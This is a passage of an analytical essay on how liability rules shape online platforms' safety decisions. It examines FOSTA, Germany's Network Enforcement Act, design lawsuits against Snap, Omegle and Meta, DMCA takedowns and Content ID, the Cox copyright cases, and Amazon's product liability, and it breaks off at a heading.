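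Craigslist had already removed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Section 230 still fully protected the site, so a platform can leave a market even when it faces no new liability. The trade moved to Backpage, which became the market leader.

### Whether the adverts had made women safer

Some supporters of FOSTA wanted these sites to close. Their critics argue that advertising online lets sex workers screen clients and stay off the street. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* calls the law a cautionary tale, citing studies that suggest it put sex workers in more danger.

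Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp produced the best-known evidence in *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (2017). Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different cities at different times from 2002, so they could compare cities that had it with cities that didn't yet. They estimated that the section reduced killings of women by about 17%, and a later version of the paper gave a range of 10% to 17%. They thought the drop came from sex workers moving indoors and finding safer clients.

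The Craigslist study is well designed, but the effect it found seems too large. Devon Brewer and colleagues (2006) estimated that sex workers made up 2.7% of American women killed between 1982 and 2000, after correcting for cases that official records missed. If that share is even roughly right for the cities in the study, preventing every killing of a sex worker would have reduced the number of women killed by about 3%. The Craigslist section might have protected some other women too, but it's hard to see how it could have protected so many. It may well have saved lives, though probably far fewer than the study estimated.

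The study also concerns the opening of one section, years before FOSTA. Closing a site reverses the benefit only if sex workers can't advertise elsewhere, but many moved to other sites in 2010 and again in 2018.

Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf's *Erased* (2020) examined FOSTA more directly, through an online survey of 98 sex workers. About a third reported more violence from clients after the law and the loss of Backpage, and nearly three quarters reported less stable finances. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who had suffered from the closures were probably more willing to take part. There is also no reliable count of trafficking victims before and after 2018, so the evidence can't show whether FOSTA achieved its main purpose.

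### Germany's fines for mishandled complaints

Germany's Network Enforcement Act took full effect in January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. It required them to give users an easy way to report illegal content, remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, generally decide harder cases within seven days, and publish regular reports on how they handled complaints. It did not require them to search for illegal posts themselves.

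The maximum fine was €5 million for an individual and €50 million for a company. These regulatory fines gave platforms different incentives for care than private lawsuits would, because the money went to the state rather than to victims and the fine didn't rise with the harm that a particular post caused. Andres and Slivko (2021) explain in *Combating Online Hate Speech* that officials punished faulty procedures rather than individual mistakes so that platforms would have less reason to delete anything questionable. By September 2021, only one fine had taken legal effect, €5 million against Facebook for a faulty report.

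Andres and Slivko compared Twitter users in Germany with users in Austria, where people speak the same language but the Act didn't apply. They sampled followers of two right-wing populist parties, the Alternative for Germany and Austria's Freedom Party. After discarding accounts they couldn't locate, they had 602 users in Germany and 735 elsewhere, mostly in Austria. They took about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019 and used Google's Perspective software to score how hateful each was.

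The average score for attacks on people's identity, such as their religion, fell by 3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, from a mean of 57%. Scores for insults and severe toxicity fell by 2 points each, but scores for threats did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The number of tweets containing identity attacks fell by about 11%, or roughly one per user per month, though this estimate is less precise. The two groups followed similar trends before 2018, and a test that assumed the law had started a year early showed no effect.

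This is decent evidence that the Act changed what people could read on Twitter, but it doesn't show how. Andres and Slivko collected the tweets afterwards, so their data didn't include posts that Twitter had deleted by then. Users may also have toned down their language or moved to another site. The decline came mostly from moderately hateful tweets, while the share of very hateful ones barely changed. That is odd for a law aimed at clearly illegal content, and it could mean that people censored themselves or that Twitter removed some rude but lawful tweets.

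The comparison with Austria also has a weakness, because the Freedom Party entered government there in December 2017, just before the Act took full effect. The average identity-attack score rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the comparison group while it fell from 0.60 to 0.57 in Germany. Andres and Slivko controlled for election days, but joining a government could change how a party's followers tweet for much longer.

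In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared attacks on refugees in German towns where many people followed far-right pages on social media with attacks in towns where few did. Attacks fell more in the first group after the Act, as would be expected if moderation reduces violence. The decline was about 1% larger for each standard deviation of far-right social media use.

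Such attacks had been falling since 2016 and might have fallen faster anyway in places that started with more of them. Still, the finding is valuable because it measures harm to people who may never have used the platforms. It also suggests the offline benefit was small.

### The evidence on over-removal

Critics had predicted that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines, and an example came within days. In January 2018 Twitter blocked the satirical magazine Titanic after it mocked a far-right politician by imitating her anti-Muslim tweets.

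By their own figures, the platforms left up most of what people reported. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed or blocked about 27% of some 215,000 reported items, and Twitter about 11% of some 265,000. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items, partly because its complaint form was hard to find, and removed about 21%. But the platforms also removed many posts under their own rules, which were often stricter than German law, and a low removal rate is weak evidence of whether they removed the right posts. Andres and Slivko note that the German government couldn't judge this in its 2020 evaluation because it lacked the data.

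In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a research group that campaigns against censorship, had lawyers examine comments deleted from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries. More than 98% of the deleted German comments were lawful, but so were about 95% of those in Sweden, which had no law like Germany's. Platforms delete spam and abuse under their own rules, and the people who run a page can delete comments for any reason, so the Act can't explain most of the deletions. It may have caused some over-removal, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

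None of the big platforms left Germany. The fines were small compared with the value of the market, and a firm could avoid them by running a competent complaints department. The Act exempted small sites, so it did not burden volunteers like those at Pounced.org. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced it.

### Suing over the design

In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed the phone's speed over a photograph. Many users believed that Snap, the app's maker, would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour.

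Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but in Lemmon v. Snap (2021) a federal appeals court reinstated it. The judges reasoned that the families were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, not as the publisher of anyone's messages, and that Snap could have made the filter safer without removing or altering any posts.

Snap withdrew the filter in June 2021, about six weeks after the court's ruling. It said that few people still used the filter and that it had already disabled it at driving speeds. A 2015 crash in Georgia had led to a separate lawsuit and a lot of press coverage, which may explain the earlier restriction, but the ruling best explains the removal. Snap presumably lost very little by removing the filter, so even a modest risk of liability would have been enough reason to do it.

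The same argument had more drastic results for Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random for video chats. In 2014 it matched an 11-year-old girl with a man who then coerced her into sending him sexual images for three years. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, had also represented Herrick against Grindr. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon let the girl's design claims proceed because Omegle could have avoided matching children with adults without reviewing what users said.

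Omegle settled and closed in November 2023, and Goldberg said the closure was part of the settlement. The site's founder, Leif K-Brooks, wrote that running it and fighting its misuse had become financially and psychologically unsustainable. By then, the BBC had linked Omegle to more than 50 prosecutions of child abusers.

Closing Omegle may have done more good than harm, but its lawful users lost a service they valued. Similar sites stayed open, so some abusers probably moved to them.

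### The social media addiction trials

Lemmon was easy in one respect, because the speed filter was dangerous whether or not anyone saw the photograph. Thousands of plaintiffs have since applied its reasoning to features that keep young people on social media, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Platforms reply that an endless feed of dull posts wouldn't hook anyone, so the alleged harm comes from what users post. The plaintiffs can answer that the same posts may hold a child's attention for much longer with autoplay than without it. Both arguments are partly right, so courts have struggled to separate harm caused by features from harm caused by posts.

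The first of these cases to reach a jury was a test case in Los Angeles, brought by a 20-year-old woman who said social media had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July. The appeals could test whether Section 230 allows this kind of claim.

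Meta can easily afford a $6 million verdict, but 2,000 verdicts of that size would cost $12 billion. Other plaintiffs may have weaker cases, so the total would probably be lower. Even so, Meta and Snap avoided a second Los Angeles verdict by settling. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reported that jury selection began on 28 October, with two plaintiffs complaining of endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of how many days in a row two users have messaged each other. Meta settled that Friday, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported the following Monday that Snap had settled with both plaintiffs, which ended the trial.

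State governments have won far larger sums. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered changes to the product, comparing Meta's platforms to factories that pollute. The changes include warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

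Later that month Meta settled with 47 other states, a week into a federal trial at which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. The states accused it of designing features that addict children, misleading the public about them, and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Under the terms that the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out, Meta must:

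- limit users under 18 to two hours a day, and block them from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the restriction;
- stop notifications to them at night and during school hours;
- hide the number of likes from them and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours;
- pay for an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states.

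The six-hour rule is the kind of duty that might have helped Herrick, though it protects only teenagers.

The states got some terms that a product liability suit might not have won. In November 2023 the federal judge in the case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had held that Section 230 barred private claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks. A defendant can agree to changes that a court couldn't order, so even a legally uncertain claim may affect safety if the defendant fears the trial enough.

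The payment may be a smaller burden for Meta than it sounds. Seventeen billion dollars over ten years averages $1.7 billion a year, under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A later report puts the maximum at $18 billion (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*). Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement, and Florida's attorney general dismissed the payments as "peanuts" (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

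Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* reports that Meta owes at least $12.1 billion, and about $5 billion more only if other major platforms accept similar features. If they do, the time cap would also fall to an hour on each platform and last ten years instead of five, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*.

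Yet Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though this would cost it more. Its stated reason was that the protections would only really work if its competitors adopted them too. It also has a commercial reason, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, in which case Meta loses the audience and the teenager gets no rest. Suing one firm at a time can move harm to other platforms, much as closing Craigslist's adult section did.

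### Lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity

The main changes since 2021 came at these times:

| Date | Change | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Snap removes the speed filter | An appeals court had revived Lemmon six weeks earlier |
| July–August 2021 | Instagram makes new accounts for under-16s private by default; YouTube turns off autoplay for under-18s; TikTok stops night-time notifications to teenagers | Britain's design code for children's data becomes enforceable on 2 September |
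| September 2021 | Instagram pauses its plan for a children's version | The Wall Street Journal had just published Facebook's internal research |
| December 2021 | Instagram introduces reminders to take a break | The head of Instagram testifies to the Senate the next day |
| November 2023 | Omegle closes | It had settled a design suit |
| September 2024 | Instagram moves teenagers to accounts with stricter defaults | The states had sued 11 months earlier; a House committee takes up a child safety bill that week |
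| August 2026 | Meta agrees to default time limits and an auditor | The states' trial is in its second week |

Regulation best explains the changes of summer 2021. Three rivals announced similar measures within about three weeks, shortly before the British code took effect and before the Journal's articles appeared. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives*, Steve Wood (2024) counted 128 child safety and privacy changes by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021. Wood is a former senior official at the agency that wrote the code, and his count gives minor and major changes equal weight, but the timing fits this explanation. Publicity clearly explains the pause in the plan for a children's Instagram.

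Lawsuits explain the changes that cost the companies most. The break reminders of 2021 were optional, and teenagers could dismiss them. The time limits of 2026 directly reduce the number of adverts Meta can show. Meta accepted them only during a trial, after more than two years of negotiation, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta also faced other pressure by then, since Australia had banned children under 16 from the main platforms in December 2025.

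These causes can't be completely separated. Ortutay traces the states' investigation to newspaper reports, beginning with the Journal's in 2021. The lawsuits then exposed more internal documents, which produced more bad publicity. If courts had dismissed the cases at the start, as they did Herrick's, much of that material would have stayed private.

Announcing a safety feature also doesn't necessarily make a product safer. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked with academics and child safety groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, and that only eight worked fully as advertised. Meta disputed the findings. The auditor may therefore be the most useful part of the settlement, because outsiders have rarely had access to the records that would show whether such features work.

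## Copyright: protection in exchange for taking material down

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. Congress created a separate shield for copyright claims in 1998 and attached conditions to it. A website that ignores a complaint about a pirated song may lose that protection, whereas Section 230 protected Grindr even though it ignored Matthew Herrick's complaints about fake profiles. Lawsuits and research have since revealed much about how online services responded to the copyright conditions.

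### The bargain of 1998

Copyright law can expose a firm that hosts other people's files to very large damages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A website whose users had posted 1,000 songs might therefore owe between $750,000 and $150 million.

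The website could owe this money even though its users did the copying. Until 2026, federal appeals courts held a firm liable for contributory infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. A firm is also liable for vicarious infringement if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) cites rulings from the 1990s suggesting that a website could be liable without knowing about the copying.

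Internet companies feared that this uncertainty would stifle innovation, while record companies and film studios feared mass piracy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gave each side something. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls it a "grand bargain", in which services are shielded from most liability and in return help copyright owners deal with infringing customers.

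### What a hosting service must do

The bargain is in section 512 of the copyright statute. Its four safe harbors cover carrying data, storing temporary copies, hosting what users post, and linking. YouTube and most social media sites rely on the hosting one.

A host must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints, and publish the agent's contact details. It must also have, and reasonably implement, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

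Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on the host's site. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on liability relating to material online*, she sends the agent a notice that identifies the picture, gives its location and states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. She declares under penalty of perjury that she acts for the copyright owner, but that penalty doesn't cover her claim that the use is illegal. The host must then remove the picture "expeditiously", a word the statute doesn't define.

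The user who posted the picture can send a counter-notice, swearing that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake. The host must then put the picture back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the photographer sues the user first. If the picture was part of an election advert that the host removed a week before the vote, the advert would not return until after the vote.

A host can also lose protection without receiving a notice. It must promptly remove material once it knows the material is infringing or knows facts that make the infringement apparent, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). But it has no duty to search for infringing material. A host that fails these conditions isn't automatically liable, because it can still argue that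 it did nothing wrong under ordinary copyright law.

Section 512 gives hosts an incentive to delete whatever anyone complains about, the same incentive that worried the judges in Zeran. A host that follows the procedure owes its user nothing for removing a lawful picture, but could owe at least $750 for keeping an infringing one. Suppose a picture earns the host $1, only one notice in twenty is valid, and only one owner in ten with a valid claim would sue. Keeping the picture would still cost the host an average of at least $3.75 in damages, plus legal fees, so it makes more money by removing the picture without checking the claim.

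### How often the notices are wrong

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, combines three studies of how this works. For the first, they surveyed and interviewed more than three dozen respondents, including online services and senders of notices. For the other two, they examined notices from Lumen, a public archive. The larger sample consisted of 1,800 of the 108 million takedown requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013, according to *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015).

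About 4% of the sampled requests targeted material that plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed to be protecting. If the sample was representative, Google received roughly 4.5 million such requests in six months. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests had features that raised doubts about their validity. Some targeted what might have been fair use, which is copying the law permits for purposes such as criticism.

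A doubtful request may still have been valid, since the researchers couldn't see private licences or know how a court would rule. The sample also came from a single search engine that dealt mostly with large automated senders, so it doesn't show the error rate at small hosts, where people may write and read the notices. But Urban and colleagues found mistakes in notices sent by people as well as by bots, so automation can't be the only cause.

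The interviews showed that services handled notices very differently. Many received few notices and had employees read each one, so they could reject obviously bad claims, though some removed material in doubtful cases to be safe. Some of the largest services received so many notices that they processed them with software and little human review. A few also filtered uploads automatically by comparing them with files that copyright owners had supplied. Because the notices in the samples went to Google, the study can't show whether services that read each notice made fewer mistakes.

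To meet the conditions in section 512, hosts appointed agents, accepted notices in a standard form and removed what the notices listed. One entrepreneur told Karaganis and Urban that notice and takedown was "written into the DNA" of the internet sector. But none of the conditions rewards a host for catching a false claim. Counter-notices were supposed to correct mistakes, though the services reported that users hardly ever sent one.

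The sender of a false notice also faces little legal risk. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, got the video restored and sued Universal. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but needs only an honest belief that the use is illegal, even an unreasonable one. A sender who checks carelessly therefore usually pays nothing, so the simple model of care would predict many of the errors.

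### Viacom v. YouTube

In 2007 Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for $1 billion. It had strong evidence that YouTube's managers knew the site was full of pirated clips. According to Fenwick's *Copyright Alert*, YouTube's own surveys suggested that 75–80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. That figure would include clips that owners had approved. But Google's financial adviser estimated that over 60% of the content was "premium" copyrighted material and that owners had authorised only 10% of that material, which would mean that more than half of YouTube's content was unauthorised.

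The Second Circuit (2012), the federal appeals court in New York, held that a host doesn't lose its protection through general awareness of this kind, only through knowledge of particular infringing clips. As Fordham IPLJ's *With YouTube in Its Cites* (2012) explains, the statute requires a host to remove infringing material, and it can't do so without knowing which material that is. A host has actual knowledge if it believes that a particular clip is infringing. It has "red flag" knowledge if it's aware of facts that would make this obvious to a reasonable person. The court sent the case back because a jury might find that YouTube had known about particular infringing clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

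This interpretation fits the statute, but it gives a host a reason not to look for infringement. Suppose YouTube's staff had watched 1,000 clips and recognised 500 as pirated. They would have had to remove all 500, whereas if they had watched none, YouTube could have left the clips up and earned advertising revenue from them until somebody complained. The court held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge, but a host that never looks may not be wilfully blind.

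A more recent case shows how little the rule requires. Athos, which owns a library of classic Latin American films, sued YouTube over unauthorised copies. Mondaq's *YouTube Safe Harbors and the Future of Platform Liability* reports that YouTube had quickly removed the videos at every web address listed in Athos's valid notices. Athos argued that YouTube should have done more because it had software that could identify uploaded videos, but the courts sided with YouTube. YouTube had complied fully with the statute, which requires a host to remove the listed copies even if others remain on the site.

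### Why YouTube built Content ID

YouTube had no duty to search for infringing videos, but it developed Content ID, a system that compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright owners. When the software finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take a share of its advertising revenue. YouTube says it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in its copyright tools.

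Litigation probably played a part in YouTube's initial decision to build its video-matching software. The head of Universal Music said publicly in September 2006 that YouTube owed the company tens of millions of dollars, Viacom sued six months later, and YouTube began testing the software in October 2007. But YouTube already had a commercial reason to build such a system before Viacom sued. In September 2006 it had promised Warner Music a system for identifying Warner's songs, as part of a deal to share advertising revenue.

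The commercial motive better explains the system's later growth. YouTube won the main legal argument in 2012 but kept expanding Content ID. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, copyright owners chose to earn money from the video in over 90% of that year's claims, and the system has brought them about $12 billion. YouTube keeps a share of this revenue, which it would lose by removing the videos. Claims rose another 14% in 2025, to 2.5 billion (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*).

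Still, copyright law made the commercial deal possible, because YouTube's risk of liability gave the record companies something to bargain with. If YouTube had had immunity like Section 230's for pirated music, it could have kept the songs and all the advertising revenue without asking Warner. A platform and a record company can split the revenue from a music video, but Content ID is a limited model for harms that sharing revenue wouldn't remedy, such as the fake profiles Herrick complained about on Grindr.

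Content ID also makes mistakes. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims in 2024 and won over 65% of those disputes. TorrentFreak reported a dispute rate of about 0.54% for automated claims, which works out to around 12 million disputes in a year, of which uploaders won nearly 8 million. In most of the disputes uploaders won, the owner dropped the claim or didn't reply in time, so some of those claims may have been valid. But many uploaders with a good case may not have filed a dispute.

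YouTube can limit who uses Content ID, its most powerful copyright tool, while section 512 provides no similar screening for takedown notices. In late 2022 about 9,000 partners had access to Content ID, and they had to show that they understood copyright and could manage the system. Anyone could use YouTube's ordinary complaint form. YouTube's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 found that the rate of attempted abuse was ten times higher on the open form than in its removal tools with limited access. People who pass a screening are probably more honest to begin with, but they could also lose their access if they abuse it. The drawback is that a photographer whose work rarely appears on the site has to find the copies herself.

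### Cox and its thirteen strikes

Cox Communications sells internet access, so it relied on the safe harbor for carrying data. That safe harbor doesn't require takedowns, because a carrier stores nothing it could take down, but it does require a genuine policy on repeat infringers.

On paper, Cox had an elaborate policy for repeat infringers. Its software counted the complaints against each account and responded with warnings, then suspensions, and in theory termination after the thirteenth complaint. According to Midpage's summary of BMG v. Cox, before September 2012 Cox rarely terminated accounts and routinely reactivated those it did terminate. Venable (2018), a law firm, reports that Cox terminated only 21 accounts over the next two years, 17 of them for unpaid bills or excessive use of bandwidth. Cox also blacklisted Rightscorp, a company that sent notices for the music publisher BMG,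 and never looked at millions of its notices.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018), Cox's internal emails showed that employees had decided to terminate certain customers at the next complaint, but kept them for the revenue when that complaint arrived. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that Cox hadn't reasonably implemented its termination policy and couldn't use the safe harbor. Cox had to prove that it met the condition, so the outcome depended on what the company had actually done.

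Sony and other record companies then sued Cox over infringement that took place in 2013 and 2014. They had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices during that period. Ochoa reports that Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

A subscriber paying Cox $60 a month would take about 139 years to cover the damages for a single song. Closing a few thousand accounts would have cost Cox far less than losing the case. Cox may have thought a lawsuit was unlikely, or it may have expected to win in the end, which it did.

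Cox also had a legitimate reason for leniency, because a notice identifies an internet connection, not the person using it. The infringer might be a teenager, a lodger or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, and some of Cox's connections served hospitals, military bases and university housing. Ochoa considers losing internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. These concerns would justify careful exceptions to the policy, but they don't excuse keeping customers because they paid well.

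### What the Supreme Court did to the safe harbor

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict against Cox. Seven justices held that a service is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to infringe. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show that the service actively encouraged infringement or has no substantial lawful use. Knowingly continuing to serve infringers isn't enough. A lower court had already cleared Cox of vicarious infringement, because its customers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed.

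Sony argued that this reading would leave the safe harbor with no effect. Justice Thomas replied for the majority that section 512 only creates defences and doesn't make anyone liable. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". According to Mass Law Blog, Cox's lawyer had conceded that the provision wouldn't "do anything at all" under such a rule.

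Her objection follows from the provider's incentives. Suppose that closing repeat infringers' accounts costs an internet provider $5 million a year. If the provider would otherwise face $50 million in expected damages, it saves $45 million by meeting the condition. If a court ruling cuts the expected damages to $1 million, it saves $4 million by ignoring the condition, even though the statute hasn't changed. State laws that protect companies after a data breach if they follow a security standard also rely on the threat of liability to give companies a reason to comply.

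Cotropia and Gibson deny that the ruling undermines the DMCA. They argue that Congress never meant the safe harbors to define liability, only to give services some protection while courts worked out the rules. They also compare an internet provider to a power company, which isn't responsible for what its customers do with the electricity. These arguments defend the Court's reading of the statute well, but they don't give internet providers a new reason to act on notices.

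The threat of piracy lawsuits against internet providers has largely disappeared. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the record companies dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks of the ruling. RCN, which says it faces the last such suit, has asked the court to dismiss it. This does not show that providers have stopped terminating infringers' accounts. Cox terminated very few even when it faced enormous damages, so its behaviour might not change much.

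Hosts have more to lose than internet providers such as Cox if they give up the safe harbor. Ochoa points out that hosts can still face claims for direct or vicarious infringement, neither of which requires intent, and that the safe harbor protects them against both. A host that sells advertising beside pirated videos may also find it harder than Cox did to deny that it profits from them.

Ignoring notices could also lead a court to infer that a host intends to encourage infringement. Six days after the ruling, a federal court in California let claims against Twitter proceed from a photographer who alleged that the company had ignored over 100 takedown notices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* says the court distinguished the case from Cox's because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. White & Case's *The Cox effect* advises online marketplaces to keep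 their takedown systems so that courts don't infer an intent to encourage it. If other courts follow this approach, answering notices will remain useful as evidence of good intentions, though a host might need to do much less than section 512 requires.

The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could investigate whether services stop complying and make some of the conditions mandatory. A service that broke a mandatory rule could face a penalty even if it wasn't liable for its users' infringement, so enforcement would no longer depend on how courts define contributory infringement.

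## Online marketplaces and dangerous products

A website that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from liability. In most states, Amazon's protection carried no comparable condition when a product supplied by a third-party seller on its site injured someone. Third-party sellers accounted for about 60% of the site's sales, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020). Amazon won this protection mainly in court, by arguing that it wasn't the seller.

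### Who counts as the seller

If a physical shop sells a battery that explodes, many states hold the shop strictly liable along with the manufacturer, even if nobody at the shop could have known about the defect. The shop may be the only business the victim can reach. It can also press its suppliers for safer goods and pass the cost of injuries back to them or on to its customers.

Amazon replied that its third-party sellers choose their products, set the prices and own the goods until a customer buys them. It compared itself to an auctioneer or the landlord of a shopping mall. It also invoked Section 230, because the sellers supplied the listings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) filed a brief supporting Amazon in Bolger.

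Spier and Van Loo report that the overwhelming majority of courts ruled for Amazon, mostly by applying a 1965 summary of tort law that limits strict liability to sellers. In one Ohio case, a teenager died after taking caffeine powder bought on the site. The father pointed out that Amazon had kept listing the powder after customer reviews linked to news reports of deaths. Amazon won, partly because it had never possessed the powder. Most courts also ruled for Amazon when it had stored and shipped the product itself, reasoning that it had never owned the goods. In 2021 the highest court in Texas ruled this way in a case where a one-year-old had swallowed a battery from a remote control.

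Amazon moved nearly every product liability case against it to federal court, avoiding many of the state judges who might have extended strict liability to marketplaces. Federal judges have to apply state law in these cases and are reluctant to change it.

The shield is partial, because a victim can still try to prove negligence. But the victim then has to show what a reasonable marketplace would have done about one listing among hundreds of millions.

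### Bolger's battery

In August 2016 Angela Bolger paid $12.30 for a replacement laptop battery on Amazon. The listing named the seller as "E-Life", a name used by the Hong Kong company Lenoge. Amazon kept the battery in its Oakland warehouse, charged Bolger's card and sent the battery in an Amazon box. Its fees were $4.87, about 40% of the price. Bolger had no contact with Lenoge and thought Amazon had sold her the battery.

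The next month Amazon suspended Lenoge, which had not answered questions about a group of safety reports on its laptop batteries. Three weeks later it blocked the account permanently. Less than a month after that, Bolger's battery exploded, and she spent two weeks in hospital with severe burns. Amazon emailed her a warning about the battery several months later, after she had sued.

If Amazon had emailed Bolger a warning when it blocked Lenoge, she would have received it before the explosion, and sending it would have cost almost nothing. Amazon could answer that nobody had yet complained about her model. The trial court rejected her claim over the missing warning and she didn't pursue it on appeal, so no higher court considered whether a careful company would have sent a warning.

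The trial court ruled for Amazon on strict liability too. It held that Amazon provided services (a website, warehousing, shipping and payment processing) and was neither the seller nor the distributor of the battery.

The appeal court reversed that decision in August 2020. It held that strict liability in California doesn't depend on who owned the product, and considered whether holding Amazon liable would serve the purposes of the rule. Bolger had little chance of collecting from anyone else. Lenoge and another defendant never appeared in court, and serving papers on a third company, in China, could have taken two to three years. Amazon could also make sellers take more care by demanding proof of safety and removing sellers from the site. And it could pass on the cost of injuries, because its contract already required sellers to reimburse it for claims and larger sellers to carry insurance.

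Amazon objected that it hadn't chosen to offer this battery. The judges answered that Amazon had chosen to run a marketplace that accepted Lenoge as a seller, and had then stored, sold and shipped Lenoge's goods for its own profit. They limited the ruling to the facts of the case and left open whether the same reasoning would apply to other websites or other kinds of sale on Amazon. Bolger still had to prove that the battery was defective.

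The judges cited Amazon's monitoring of complaints as evidence that the company could influence safety, much as the Prodigy ruling held a service liable because it tried to moderate. But the incentive differs, because a marketplace that stopped monitoring would still control the sale and would have to pay for more injuries.

### Oberdorf's dog collar

A federal appeals court had reached a similar result a year earlier, under Pennsylvania law, in Heather Oberdorf's case. Oberdorf was walking her dog when a ring on its collar broke and the leash sprang back, permanently blinding her in one eye. She had bought the collar on Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang, which shipped it from Nevada. Neither she nor Amazon could find anyone from The Furry Gang afterwards.

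Judge Roth (2019), in *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc*, held for a divided panel that Amazon counted as a seller. An Amazon executive had admitted that the company generally took no precautions to ensure that sellers were in good legal standing in their own countries. It also had no process for checking that a customer could sue them. Sellers could contact customers only through Amazon, which made it easier for them to stay hidden. The dissenting judge objected that strict liability would force Amazon into a fundamentally new business model, since it didn't generally check products for danger. The warning about cost is fair, but the lack of routine checks was also part of the safety problem.

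The full court set aside the panel's decision within weeks, and in June 2020 it referred the question to Pennsylvania's highest court (Third Circuit, 2020). The parties settled before that court answered. In California, however, a second appeal court followed Bolger in a 2021 hoverboard case, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. A customer's rights therefore depend heavily on the state, even when the product and the warehouse are the same.

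### How much care Amazon took

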